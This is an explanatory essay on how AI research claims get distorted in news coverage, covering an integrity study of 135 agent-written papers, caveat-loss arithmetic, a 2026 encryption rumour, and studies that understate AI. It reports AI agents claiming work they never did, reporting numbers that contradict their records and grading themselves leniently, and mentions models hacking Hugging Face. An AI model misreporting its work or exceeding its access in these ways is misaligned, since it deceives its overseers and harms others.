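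A paper had to satisfy every check to pass that part. Of the 114 papers that failed, 104 would still have failed if 90% of the checks had been enough. The paper did not match its own code in 90 of the failures, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and the agent claimed to have done work it had not done in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

EconoTimes cleared up the headline's ambiguity in its first sentence by describing the papers as AI-generated and giving the total of 135. It also said the study was a preprint, which many outlets leave out. But it did not say who graded the papers. The grader was GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that was also one of the nine systems compared and ranked first. A model might favour its own work, so Astra's lead warrants more caution than the finding that no paper passed.

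The story instead implied that scientists had set the standards and then examined the papers themselves. It also reported that the agents had been too lenient in "58 of 64 self-assessments", but Lee and colleagues had inspected the records of 64 papers and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them.

Le Fil IA had summarised the same study a month earlier. Its opening paragraph gave the correct figures but wrongly described human specialists as being in charge of the evaluation. The commentary underneath, also machine-written, repeated that mistake and added another.

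| | *Into the Unknown* | EconoTimes headline | EconoTimes story | Le Fil IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the papers | Nine AI agents, for a test | Unclear | AI agents | AI agents |
| Papers that failed on integrity | 114 of 135 | 114, with no total | 114 of 135 | 114 of 135 |
| Papers claiming work never done | 68 | Not mentioned | "Some" | All 114 |
| Who graded them | An AI model, using conditions the scientists had set | "Researchers" | Scientists, by implication | "Qualified human judges" |

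Le Fil IA's errors may have started in The Decoder's story, but the second model that was supposed to check the sources did not catch them. The claim that all 114 papers contained invented experiments probably also stems from the abstract by Lee and colleagues, which says that papers failed "most often" because they claimed work that was never done or reported contradictory numbers. By their own count, the most common fault was a mismatch between paper and code. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that invented experiments explained nearly all the failures.

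These details were not hard to get right in a small space. The headline "114 of 135 AI-written papers fail integrity check" is shorter than the EconoTimes one and can't be mistaken for an accusation against human researchers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same 135 papers, names the AI judge in a single sentence.

Checking the paper would have fixed most of these errors, but the paper itself is inconsistent. The main results list three agents with at least one paper that passed the integrity check, while a later passage describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only one. Elsewhere, the total is given as 105 papers instead of 135. These discrepancies look like leftovers from an earlier draft with seven agents. A person reading the whole paper would probably notice them, but software that extracts a few sentences for a summary could pick the wrong ones.

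## What repeated retelling does to a claim

Le Fil IA's readers learned about the 135 AI-written papers from a summary of a news story about a study. Even if each step loses only one detail, the losses add up, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how quickly.

### How quickly a caveat disappears

Suppose everyone who retells a claim has the same chance, p, of keeping a caveat, and nobody restores it once it is lost. The caveat then survives n retellings with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.8, it survives five retellings with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

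| Chance of keeping the caveat each time | After 3 retellings | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

If writers kept a caveat nine times out of ten when retelling a claim, only about a third of the versions would still contain it after ten retellings.

The same formula works for qualifiers, and most claims have several. The Model M result has at least six: the version, the reasoning setting, the lack of web search, the written cases, the ban on reference tools and the preprint status. If each has an 80% chance of surviving each retelling, an average of about two will remain after five retellings, and all six will remain in only about one chain in 800. The second figure assumes that retellers drop each qualifier separately. An editor is more likely to delete "March release, reasoning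 on, no web search" all at once, which raises the chance that all six survive but leaves the average at about two.

Some retellers are also less careful than others, and one careless step makes a caveat less likely to survive than the average p would suggest. In the press-release trial by Adams and colleagues, 80% of news stories left out a caveat that was in the release, so p at that step was only about 0.2. In a chain with one such step and four where p is 0.95, the average is still 0.8, but the caveat has only a 0.16 probability of surviving all five steps, half the earlier figure.

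The formula also underestimates how often later retellings include the caveat, because retellers can go back to the paper. Suppose a quarter of them do so while the rest work from the version they received, and each still has an 80% chance of including a caveat they have seen. The chance that a retelling includes the caveat then falls towards 50% and stays there. It is 54% after five retellings, compared with 33% if nobody checks, and 50% after ten, compared with 11%. These numbers are invented, but in general even occasional checking keeps a caveat from eventually disappearing, as it would if nobody checked.

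Some versions of a story spread faster than others. If versions without the caveat get twice as many reposts as versions with it, each round of reposting halves the odds that a reader will see the caveat, even if nobody edits a word.

### When a yes becomes a no

A report such as "the system beat the doctors" can turn into its opposite. Suppose each reteller passes on a yes-or-no report correctly with probability p and otherwise reverses it. Two reversals cancel out, so the report is right after n retellings if the number of reversals is even, which has probability (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ)/2.

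Suppose each reteller keeps a claim intact with probability p and reverses it otherwise, and let r be the chance that the report is right at some point in the chain. After one more retelling, the report is right if it was right and the reteller kept it, or if it was wrong and the reteller reversed it, so the new chance is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Subtracting one half gives (2p − 1)(r − ½), so each retelling multiplies the difference between the report's chance of being right and one half by 2p − 1.

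Suppose a paper answers a yes-or-no question, and each retelling has a 90% chance of repeating the answer it received and a 10% chance of reversing it. A reader who guessed would match the paper 50% of the time, and each retelling keeps 80% of the report's lead over guessing. The report therefore matches the paper 66% of the time after five retellings and 55% after ten.

The formula treats the two kinds of mistake as equally likely, but a reteller may find "AI beats doctors" a better story than "AI does not beat doctors". Suppose that at each step a "no" becomes a "yes" 10% of the time, and a "yes" becomes a "no" only 2% of the time. After five steps, 92% of true claims would arrive as a "yes", but so would 39% of false ones. In a very long chain, 83% of reports would be a "yes" whether or not the original claim was true.

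Complete reversals are probably much rarer than changes in strength, such as "may" becoming "does". The formula also assumes that the next person can't spot an error, but someone who knows the subject might notice that a report makes no sense and look it up.

### Why ten reposts count as one report

Readers who see a claim in ten places may feel that ten people have confirmed it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a reader updates on each report by multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

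Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A source would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. After one report, the odds are 2 to 9, or 18%. If ten sources investigated independently and each reported the claim, the combined ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024, and the probability would rise to 99%.

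Now suppose that nine of the ten reports are reposts of the first. If the people who reposted it did not check the claim, they would have been just as likely to repost it had the claim been false. Each repost therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader's probability that the claim is true should stay at 18%.

| Independent sources behind ten reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
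|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99% |

Reposts can provide a little evidence if some people check the claim before sharing it. If each of the nine reposts had a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the probability would rise from 18% to about 26%, still far from 99%.

In practice, it is hard to tell how many sources a claim has. A repost with a link is easy to trace, but stories by ten reporters look independent even if all ten worked from one press release. Some of the health press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied led to ten stories each. A reader who counted those as ten separate findings would be wrong even if every reporter had been accurate.

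### Accurate stories about unusual results

Coverage can also mislead by reporting only some results. Suppose 20 teams test the same AI tool, and its true effect is to improve people's work by 5 points on some scale. The teams' results differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 1 and 9. The highest of the 20 will be about 12.5 on average. If newspapers cover only that team, every story can be correct and readers will still get an estimate about two and a half times the true improvement.

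A reporter who prefers failures would create the opposite error. The lowest of the 20 results will be about −2.5 on average, so an equally accurate story could report that the tool makes people worse.

If 20 teams test a useless tool at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them finds a significant effect by luck. News of one positive result is therefore weak evidence unless readers know how many other teams tested the tool.

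News outlets have plenty of room for this kind of selection, since they covered only 3.3% of the papers that Yang and colleagues examined. Nobody knows how much the covered results differed from the rest. In machine learning, the best of 20 results might also reflect more than luck, because one team may have used a stronger model or better settings. The story would then describe that system accurately but not the typical one.

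### What happens when people pass on a text

The formulas treat each loss as an accident, but people also change a message to suit what they already believe. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how messages about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, changed as they passed along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the versions in different chains grew less alike.

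The participants' sense of how dangerous triclosan was survived retelling better than the facts did. People adjusted the message to match their own view of the risk, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of the process, small biases tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

This is a reason to doubt that p is the same for every caveat. Someone who already believes that AI outperforms doctors may be more likely to forget the ban on reference tools than someone who doubts it. A chain of like-minded people could all drop the same kind of caveat. But the participants were ordinary people talking about a chemical, so we can't use the experiment to estimate p for reporters with a paper in front of them.

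In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) studied a kind of retelling closer to science news. They asked online workers to shorten the abstracts of medical papers in stages, with each worker starting from the previous worker's summary. Other workers cut the original abstract directly to the final length. Because the final texts were equally short, the comparison separates the distortion caused by repeated rewriting from that caused by brevity.

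Repeated summarising introduced more errors, but when the intermediate summaries were good, the final version was less distorted than one made directly from the abstract. A careful press release could therefore help a reporter who has little time to shorten a technical paper.

The conclusion of an abstract, which contains its main message, was distorted the most. Summaries that reworded the text preserved its meaning better than summaries that copied pieces of it. A copied sentence can mean something different without the one before it.

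### What happens when language models pass on a text

Researchers can repeat such experiments cheaply with language models, because one model can play every person in the chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT material from older studies with people. Like the people in those studies, it was more likely to keep negative, threatening and social information, and details that fitted gender stereotypes.

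*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) had models repeatedly rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text. The researchers tracked properties such as length, positivity and toxicity, and found that texts could drift towards particular values over many rounds. The drift was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Testing a single rewrite was not enough to predict how a text would end up after many.

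In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated texts repeatedly. Errors accumulated at a rate that depended on the languages and the complexity of the translation chain. More restrictive instructions reduced the errors.

All three studies used models that are now old, and none measured whether retellings keep the conditions attached to a benchmark result. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many chatbots broaden a finding in a single summary, but repeated summaries may not broaden it by the same amount each time. For example, once "Model M diagnosed 86% of the cases" has become "AI outperforms doctors", later summaries can't make the claim much broader.

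### The encryption rumour, 25 to 29 November 2026

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA, a form of encryption that protects much of the web. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding which prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. Ordinary computers using known methods would take far too long to break RSA-2048, a widely used version. The company had supposedly found a polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows relatively slowly as the number gets longer.

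Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, became the claim's best-known source. His 25 November post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), was mainly about a remarkable week in which AI companies had settled several old problems in mathematics. Near the end, he addressed questions people had been asking him about encryption. He was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs had one or more "bombshells" in that area, but he was much less sure what they were, and he worried that exact statements had been "mangled in a game of Telephone".

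He was certain of one claim and doubted another. Several reliable people might know that a lab has found something, while the details come from one person who misunderstood them. "Multiple sources" would then be much stronger evidence that there was a discovery than that any description of it was accurate.

Two retellings from the next few hours treated this distinction differently. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) kept the doubt in its headline, and its subheading added that the site had found no public confirmation. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) opened by reporting that Aaronson, "citing multiple sources", had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a polynomial-time way to factor large numbers. It kept the word "may" but attributed to his sources the kind of detail he had said he could not vouch for. His post never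 mentions factoring, though the detail may have come from the comments, where he had been answering readers.

BigGo Finance named six AI-generated papers from Google as a likely origin of the rumour. According to Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency storage device maker Ledger, those papers proved how long an existing factoring method takes without relying on unproven assumptions. They did not contain a faster method. Retelling could have turned "AI proves a result about factoring" into "AI can factor quickly", but nobody has shown that the rumour started this way.

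On 27 November Aaronson tried again with a comic dialogue between himself and a caller from a financial newsletter. In *Every call* (2026), he wrote that he had specific information about one coming breakthrough, which "will not lead to imminent danger" for any encryption in use. He had also heard rumours of worse discoveries, which he could not confirm but took seriously because many earlier rumours about the labs had been correct.

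That evening EconoTimes ran a story headlined *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), but he had not rejected them. BigGo Finance had linked him to a report of fast factoring, and within two days EconoTimes reported that he had denied one, although his own two posts were consistent with each other. The formula describes this kind of reversal, except that his original answer was "I don't know." Retellers treated the question as having only a yes or no answer and replaced his with one of those.

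### Musk and the German agency

Over the weekend of 28 and 29 November, Elon Musk replied on X to a claim that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, writing that he had "heard this from a few people". On Monday the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said that its cryptographers were reviewing the matter intensively and that it would not comment further until they had finished. *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, included both statements and added that no AI lab had publicly made the claim.

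Other sites strengthened both statements. EconoTimes' *Germany's BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026) turned hearsay into Musk's own assertion, reporting that he had "said RSA-2048 might be breakable". Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Futurism, 2026) quoted the agency correctly in the text, but the headline described the agency as warning that RSA "May Have Been Cracked" and presented this as a sign that the rumours were gaining traction.

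Neither Musk's post nor the review was strong evidence. The people Musk had heard from may have read the same posts as everyone else. A security agency would examine such a serious claim whether it was true or false, so the review should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it was true. Citing the review to support the rumour also counts the rumour twice, because the rumour prompted the review.

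Futurism also had some better evidence, reporting that an Anthropic engineer had shared a link to a statement that a panel of 21 cryptography experts had not yet published. This made it more likely that an announcement was coming, but not that it would be about RSA. Later that day, in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, Tangermann (2026) explained that the announcement might have nothing to do with RSA. Anyone who saw only the first headline would have missed this.

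### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic published its papers on 30 November. They concern post-quantum cryptography, a group of newer methods intended to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. Several of these methods rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The title leaked a few hours before publication. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from a text that changes if any letter does. He wanted to keep the title secret but be able to prove later that he had known it. Another user had AI models guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. Unlike the RSA rumour, the leaked title could not change as it spread, because anyone could check it against the hash.

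Aaronson (2026) then explained the result for outsiders in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing that AI had discovered a quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems behind some of the new standards. He saw no imminent danger because the algorithm needs a quantum computer and would be impractically slow even on one, and because existing systems do not rely on these lattice methods alone. He still considered it "a huge development" because later researchers often make such algorithms faster.

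Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained an early copy, confirmed that the result was "very significant" and did not concern RSA. Kobeissi added that it was fine to "defuse that rumor since it was silly to begin with". His description of the result was accurate, but his dismissal of the rumour went further than his evidence, because a paper on lattices can't rule out that a lab has a different, unpublished result. Aaronson had drawn this distinction three days earlier, and repeated it in his post on the papers. He had no specific information about more dangerous results, only rumours "whose chain of custody I can't trace".

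The German security company HiSolutions reached a similar verdict on the papers themselves. Its analysis, *Claudes Angriff auf die Kryptografie bleibt Theorie* ("Claude's attack on cryptography remains theory", 2026), found no practical attack on the post-quantum standards. The analysis appeared on 2 December. Its title was right about the papers, but by the end of that day it was no longer a good summary of the whole subject.

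### From "nothing was broken" to the joint statement

By 1 December a reader could reasonably have concluded that the affair was a false alarm. That day the machine learning researcher Ben Recht published *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), a post with a subtitle about "irresponsible rumor mongering". He argued that useful quantum computers do not exist and said he was not frightened of one destroying encryption. This was a reason to be calm about the lattice papers, but it had less bearing on the original rumour, which was about ordinary computers.

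On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had privately told them about discoveries. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the discoveries affected "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA (2026) advised those responsible for the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods.

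A reporter who quoted only one of the agencies' two documents could write an alarming story or a soothing one without misquoting anybody. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that the NSA notice described the discoveries as "a significant threat" and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. Both documents can be true if the threat is serious but will take time to develop.

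In Newsweek's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto (2026) explained that the discoveries created a further threat on top of existing concerns about quantum computers. The headline mentioned only the quantum threat, which people had known about for decades.

Reassurance continued after the warning. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was "no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption". This was defensible, because a weakness is not a working attack and nobody outside a small group had seen the details. But "no evidence" meant no public evidence, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing had happened.

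The next day, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that people were mixing up the published lattice work with the discoveries that companies had disclosed to the government. NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had issued one short statement without technical details, and Soghoian understood that people who knew more were sworn to secrecy. The secrecy may have been justified, but it removed the main protection against repeated errors, because reporters had no paper to check the RSA claim against.

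On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but brought forward their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027.

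| | The rumour about RSA | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | People on social media; no lab | Anthropic, 30 November | US agencies, 2 December; Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
| What it concerns | RSA-2048 | Mathematics behind some post-quantum methods | Some encryption now in use, not named |
| Needs a quantum computer | No | Yes | Not disclosed |
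| Immediate danger | Possibly, if true | No | No, according to the agencies and companies |

"AI broke RSA" therefore went further than the evidence throughout. No lab claimed it, and because the companies named no algorithm, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect RSA. "Nothing was broken" was a fair guess on 30 November if it meant that nobody had published a practical attack. If it meant that the labs had found nothing, it was out of date two days later, when the US issued its warning. The experts' reassurance of 3 December was also out of date after two days, when the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses.

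Aaronson's original version has held up best. He was nearly certain that the labs had found something important, but unsure what it was. Many retellers kept the drama but replaced the uncertainty with the claim that AI had broken RSA, much as people in the triclosan experiment preserved their sense of danger better than the facts. One episode can't show how often this happens, and rumours about secret discoveries are unusual because nobody can consult the original. Still, correcting an inflated claim can create an understated one, as it did here when people who had good reason to dismiss "AI broke RSA" then dismissed the possibility of any discovery.

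The price of Bitcoin is a poor measure of the panic, though some people used it as one. According to The Rupture Brief, Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on 1 December and was near $43,200 on the afternoon of 5 December, more than 25% lower. It had already been falling, and an official warning arrived on 2 December, so the rumour can't have caused the whole drop. The joint statement lifted the price by about $1,400 within three minutes, but the gain had vanished by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's signatures also use elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics from RSA, and the companies have not disclosed whether the weaknesses affect them.

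## Coverage that understates what AI can do

Understatement can begin with a rumour, like the one about RSA, or with an accurate study of a model that is no longer the best one.

### How an accurate failure becomes "AI can't"

Suppose a law school tests a chatbot on 200 questions about contracts in March 2025. To save money, the researchers use a cheap model with its reasoning mode off, and it gets 55% right. They name the model in their methods section but conclude in the abstract that "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning". A journal publishes the paper in February 2026, and a newspaper runs "AI struggles with the law" the same week. A solicitor finds the story that December, 21 months after the test.

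The 55% figure is correct throughout, but the headline's present tense makes it sound current. A better model was already on sale when the researchers ran their test. The results became public eleven months later, and the solicitor read about them ten months after that.

Reports of success go out of date in the same way. If the model had scored 75%, the claim that "AI gets three quarters of legal questions right" would probably be too low by December. An outdated report of failure may do more harm, though, because a reader who believes a tool doesn't work has little reason to try the next version.

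### The frontier-gap audit

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far published tests lag behind the best available models. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They then used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result.

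To compare the models, the researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. The index covers about 165 models and sets GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model available on the test date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so a team that tested nothing better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model available would be 7.9 points behind.

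The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with a calculable gap. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the typical paper was around ten months behind. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

About 17% of papers tested the best model available and so had no gap. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of those 810 papers wrote only "ChatGPT" without a version, which the audit treats as GPT-3.5. Assuming they used a stronger model lowers the overall median gap to 9.01.

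The size of the gap depends even more on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, then tried other assumptions.

| When the tests took place | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication (assumed) | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier (assumed; the main result) | 10.45 |
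| 365 days earlier (assumed) | 3.83 |
| On the date the paper states (746 papers) | 3.52 |

If the tests were run earlier, the competition was weaker at the time, so the gap is smaller. The figure in the last row, which doesn't rely on guessed dates, is only a third of the main result. Perhaps researchers who record their test dates also choose their models more carefully. Or perhaps the usual delay between testing and publication is closer to a year than to six months, in which case slow publishing explains more of the lag than the choice of an old model does. The audit can't separate these explanations.

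The first row may be the most useful for news coverage, because reporters write about a paper when it comes out and their readers will compare the result with the chatbot they have at the time. By that measure, the typical paper is more than a year behind. This is only a rough guide, because the rows cover slightly different sets of papers.

Some of the lag comes from testing a company's cheaper model. In 4,014 papers, the same company already offered a stronger model of about the same age, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. That figure depends heavily on one pair of models, because about two thirds of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. The audit counts two models as the same age if they were released no more than 90 days apart, and it used dates for this pair that were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI gives a release date for GPT-4 that is one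 day earlier, which puts the pair over the limit and cuts the median to 8.54.

The other half of the problem is the class-level claim, which the software found in a little over 40% of abstracts. When Gringras and Salahshoor compared its labels with their own coding of 231 papers, it had missed about a quarter of the class-level claims and raised few false alarms. Correcting for these errors gives the estimate of 52.5% (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The two researchers did not always agree, and using only one researcher's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%. The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim are also rising by about 23% a year.

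A claim about LLMs as a class isn't necessarily wrong. The audit counts such claims the same way whether they are based on a dozen leading models or a single weak one, and whether they are favorable ("LLMs outperform lawyers") or unfavorable ("LLMs struggle with the law").

The researchers write that a large gap between a tested model and the frontier does not make a finding wrong. They did not repeat any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the failures a better model would have avoided. Some weaknesses may persist in every model so far. The researchers also didn't trace any claim from an abstract to a newspaper. Their search missed an estimated 40% of relevant papers in two large topic areas, and a single index can undervalue a model built for one specialised job. However, the gap was also positive and growing on two other capability scales.

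Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would lag further behind the best available models than papers with positive ones. They found no such difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). The literature gives an outdated picture of AI, but their audit provides no evidence that pessimistic researchers get their results by testing weaker models. Their main proposal is a reporting checklist that would at least let readers see how old a result is.

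### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A test can also make a model look worse when its skill has barely changed. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, posted a preprint comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Every number in the test was prime, so the test measured how often the model said "prime". A program that always gave that answer would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero.

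A program that ignores the number it is given could answer "prime" at random 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June. It would have no skill in either month, but its apparent progress would depend on which numbers it had to judge.

| Numbers in the test | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half prime, half not | 50% | 50% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | 13% | 87% |

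The bottom row shows the opposite trend because only about one number in nine in that range is prime, so "not prime" is usually the right answer. A journalist with those results could have written that GPT-4 had improved astonishingly in three months. The preprint did report a similar apparent improvement for the cheaper GPT-3.5, from 7.4% to 86.8% on the same all-prime test.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compiled the list of pitfalls in AI journalism, tested the models on numbers that weren't prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argue that the model's default answer had changed and that neither version could do the task.

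Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the paper with a test that was half primes and half other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 84% to 51%. The drop was real, and the researchers attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to work through the steps when asked. But a fall to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, is very different from a fall to 2.4%, which seems to describe a model that was almost always wrong.

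Fortune reported in a headline that July that ChatGPT's accuracy on a simple maths problem had fallen from 98% to 2%. The numbers matched the preprint, but readers couldn't tell from the headline that the correct answer was always the same. Many people were already complaining that GPT-4 had become worse, and the study seemed to prove them right.

Another result in the preprint had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's coding answers that would run exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer would simply have deleted the marks. The preprint was about whether GPT-4's behavior changed over time, and both results mattered to companies whose software relied on it staying the same. But they were poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do, and they are now only of historical interest.

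### The 60% figure for AI search

In July 2026, readers could still find the claim that AI search tools get more than 60% of their answers wrong. This figure and the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail both date from 2025 and are easy to remember.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes tests from February 2025. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

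The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, a bad result on a job that an older technology did easily, and they seldom hedged. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but hedged only 15 times. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links.

Tracing a quotation to its source is a narrow task, however. The study contains no evidence about how often search tools give wrong answers to other kinds of questions, such as how to renew a passport. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' software from reading their sites. The researchers still considered the test fair, because a tool that couldn't find an article should have declined to answer.

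Error rates also varied widely among the tools in the pooled figure. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3, then a test version, 94%. Each tool had equal weight, however many people used it. Leaving out Grok 3 alone would lower a pooled rate of 60% to about 55%. "Wrong" seems to include partly wrong answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but TechSpot reports that 57% of its answers, or 114, were completely inaccurate.

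The researchers ran each query once, acknowledged that their design might not reflect typical use, and warned against extending the findings to all models. The retellings were less careful. GovTech's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* answered its headline with "Sixty percent of the time", then explained the task underneath. Anyone who stopped at the answer would have thought the figure applied to AI search engines in general.

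Futurism went further, suggesting that honesty might reveal "just how useless the AI models can be". Its example was Microsoft's Copilot, which declined more questions than it answered. But the researchers wanted the tools to decline when they couldn't identify an article. Declining made Copilot less helpful but also kept it from misleading people.

By July 2026 the Columbia figure was 17 months old, and the products it described had since been replaced or revised. Some of the problem remains. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reports that AI tools may be inventing less but still present wrong answers confidently. Writers who want to make that point can cite newer evidence. Those who use the Columbia figure can keep it accurate by including the date, as in "in February 2025, eight tools misidentified most news excerpts."

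### Gebru and Bender's case against the companies

Cases like these suggest that the public hears too little about what AI can do. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argue that exaggeration is the larger error. MIT Technology Review published their essay "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype" in September 2026, and it soon appeared in other languages.

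*主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the Japanese edition of an essay by Gebru and Bender, begins with several events from 2026. Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. According to the essay, Anthropic did so proudly and Meta reluctantly. Anthropic announced a mathematical breakthrough, and OpenAI soon announced another.

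Gebru and Bender object that the media covered these events breathlessly and repeated the companies' descriptions of their software in human terms. They believe the companies chose that language to make their products seem powerful and close to general intelligence. According to the essay's introduction, specialists who looked into the events found that the hacking was mainly a failure of security practice and that the mathematics was less new than it appeared.

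Their argument is also about blame. Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), opens by summarising their claim that calling software a "superintelligence" or a "rogue model" treats the product as the one that acted, which lets the company advertise something superhuman and avoid answering for its own decisions. Gebru made the same point in October to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. The headline of the interview, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), warns against letting "models out of control" become an excuse for companies.

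In May, Bender had described a wider pattern of companies making "unsubstantiated claims of power", which she thinks draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). On this view, frightening announcements can be as effective as flattering ones at advertising a company.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, "AI can't do legal reasoning" is as badly formed as "AI outperforms doctors", and the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor counted have the same fault whether they are pessimistic or enthusiastic.

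Other critics care less about whether the claims are accurate. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) contends that hype is harmful because it helps the industry concentrate power and spread its products without democratic control, not because it misdescribes AI. He therefore wants people to contest the companies' power, and doubts that educating the public about the technology is the right response. His argument doesn't depend on how well AI performs, so better benchmark scores can't refute it, and it isn't evidence that AI performs badly.

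### The replies

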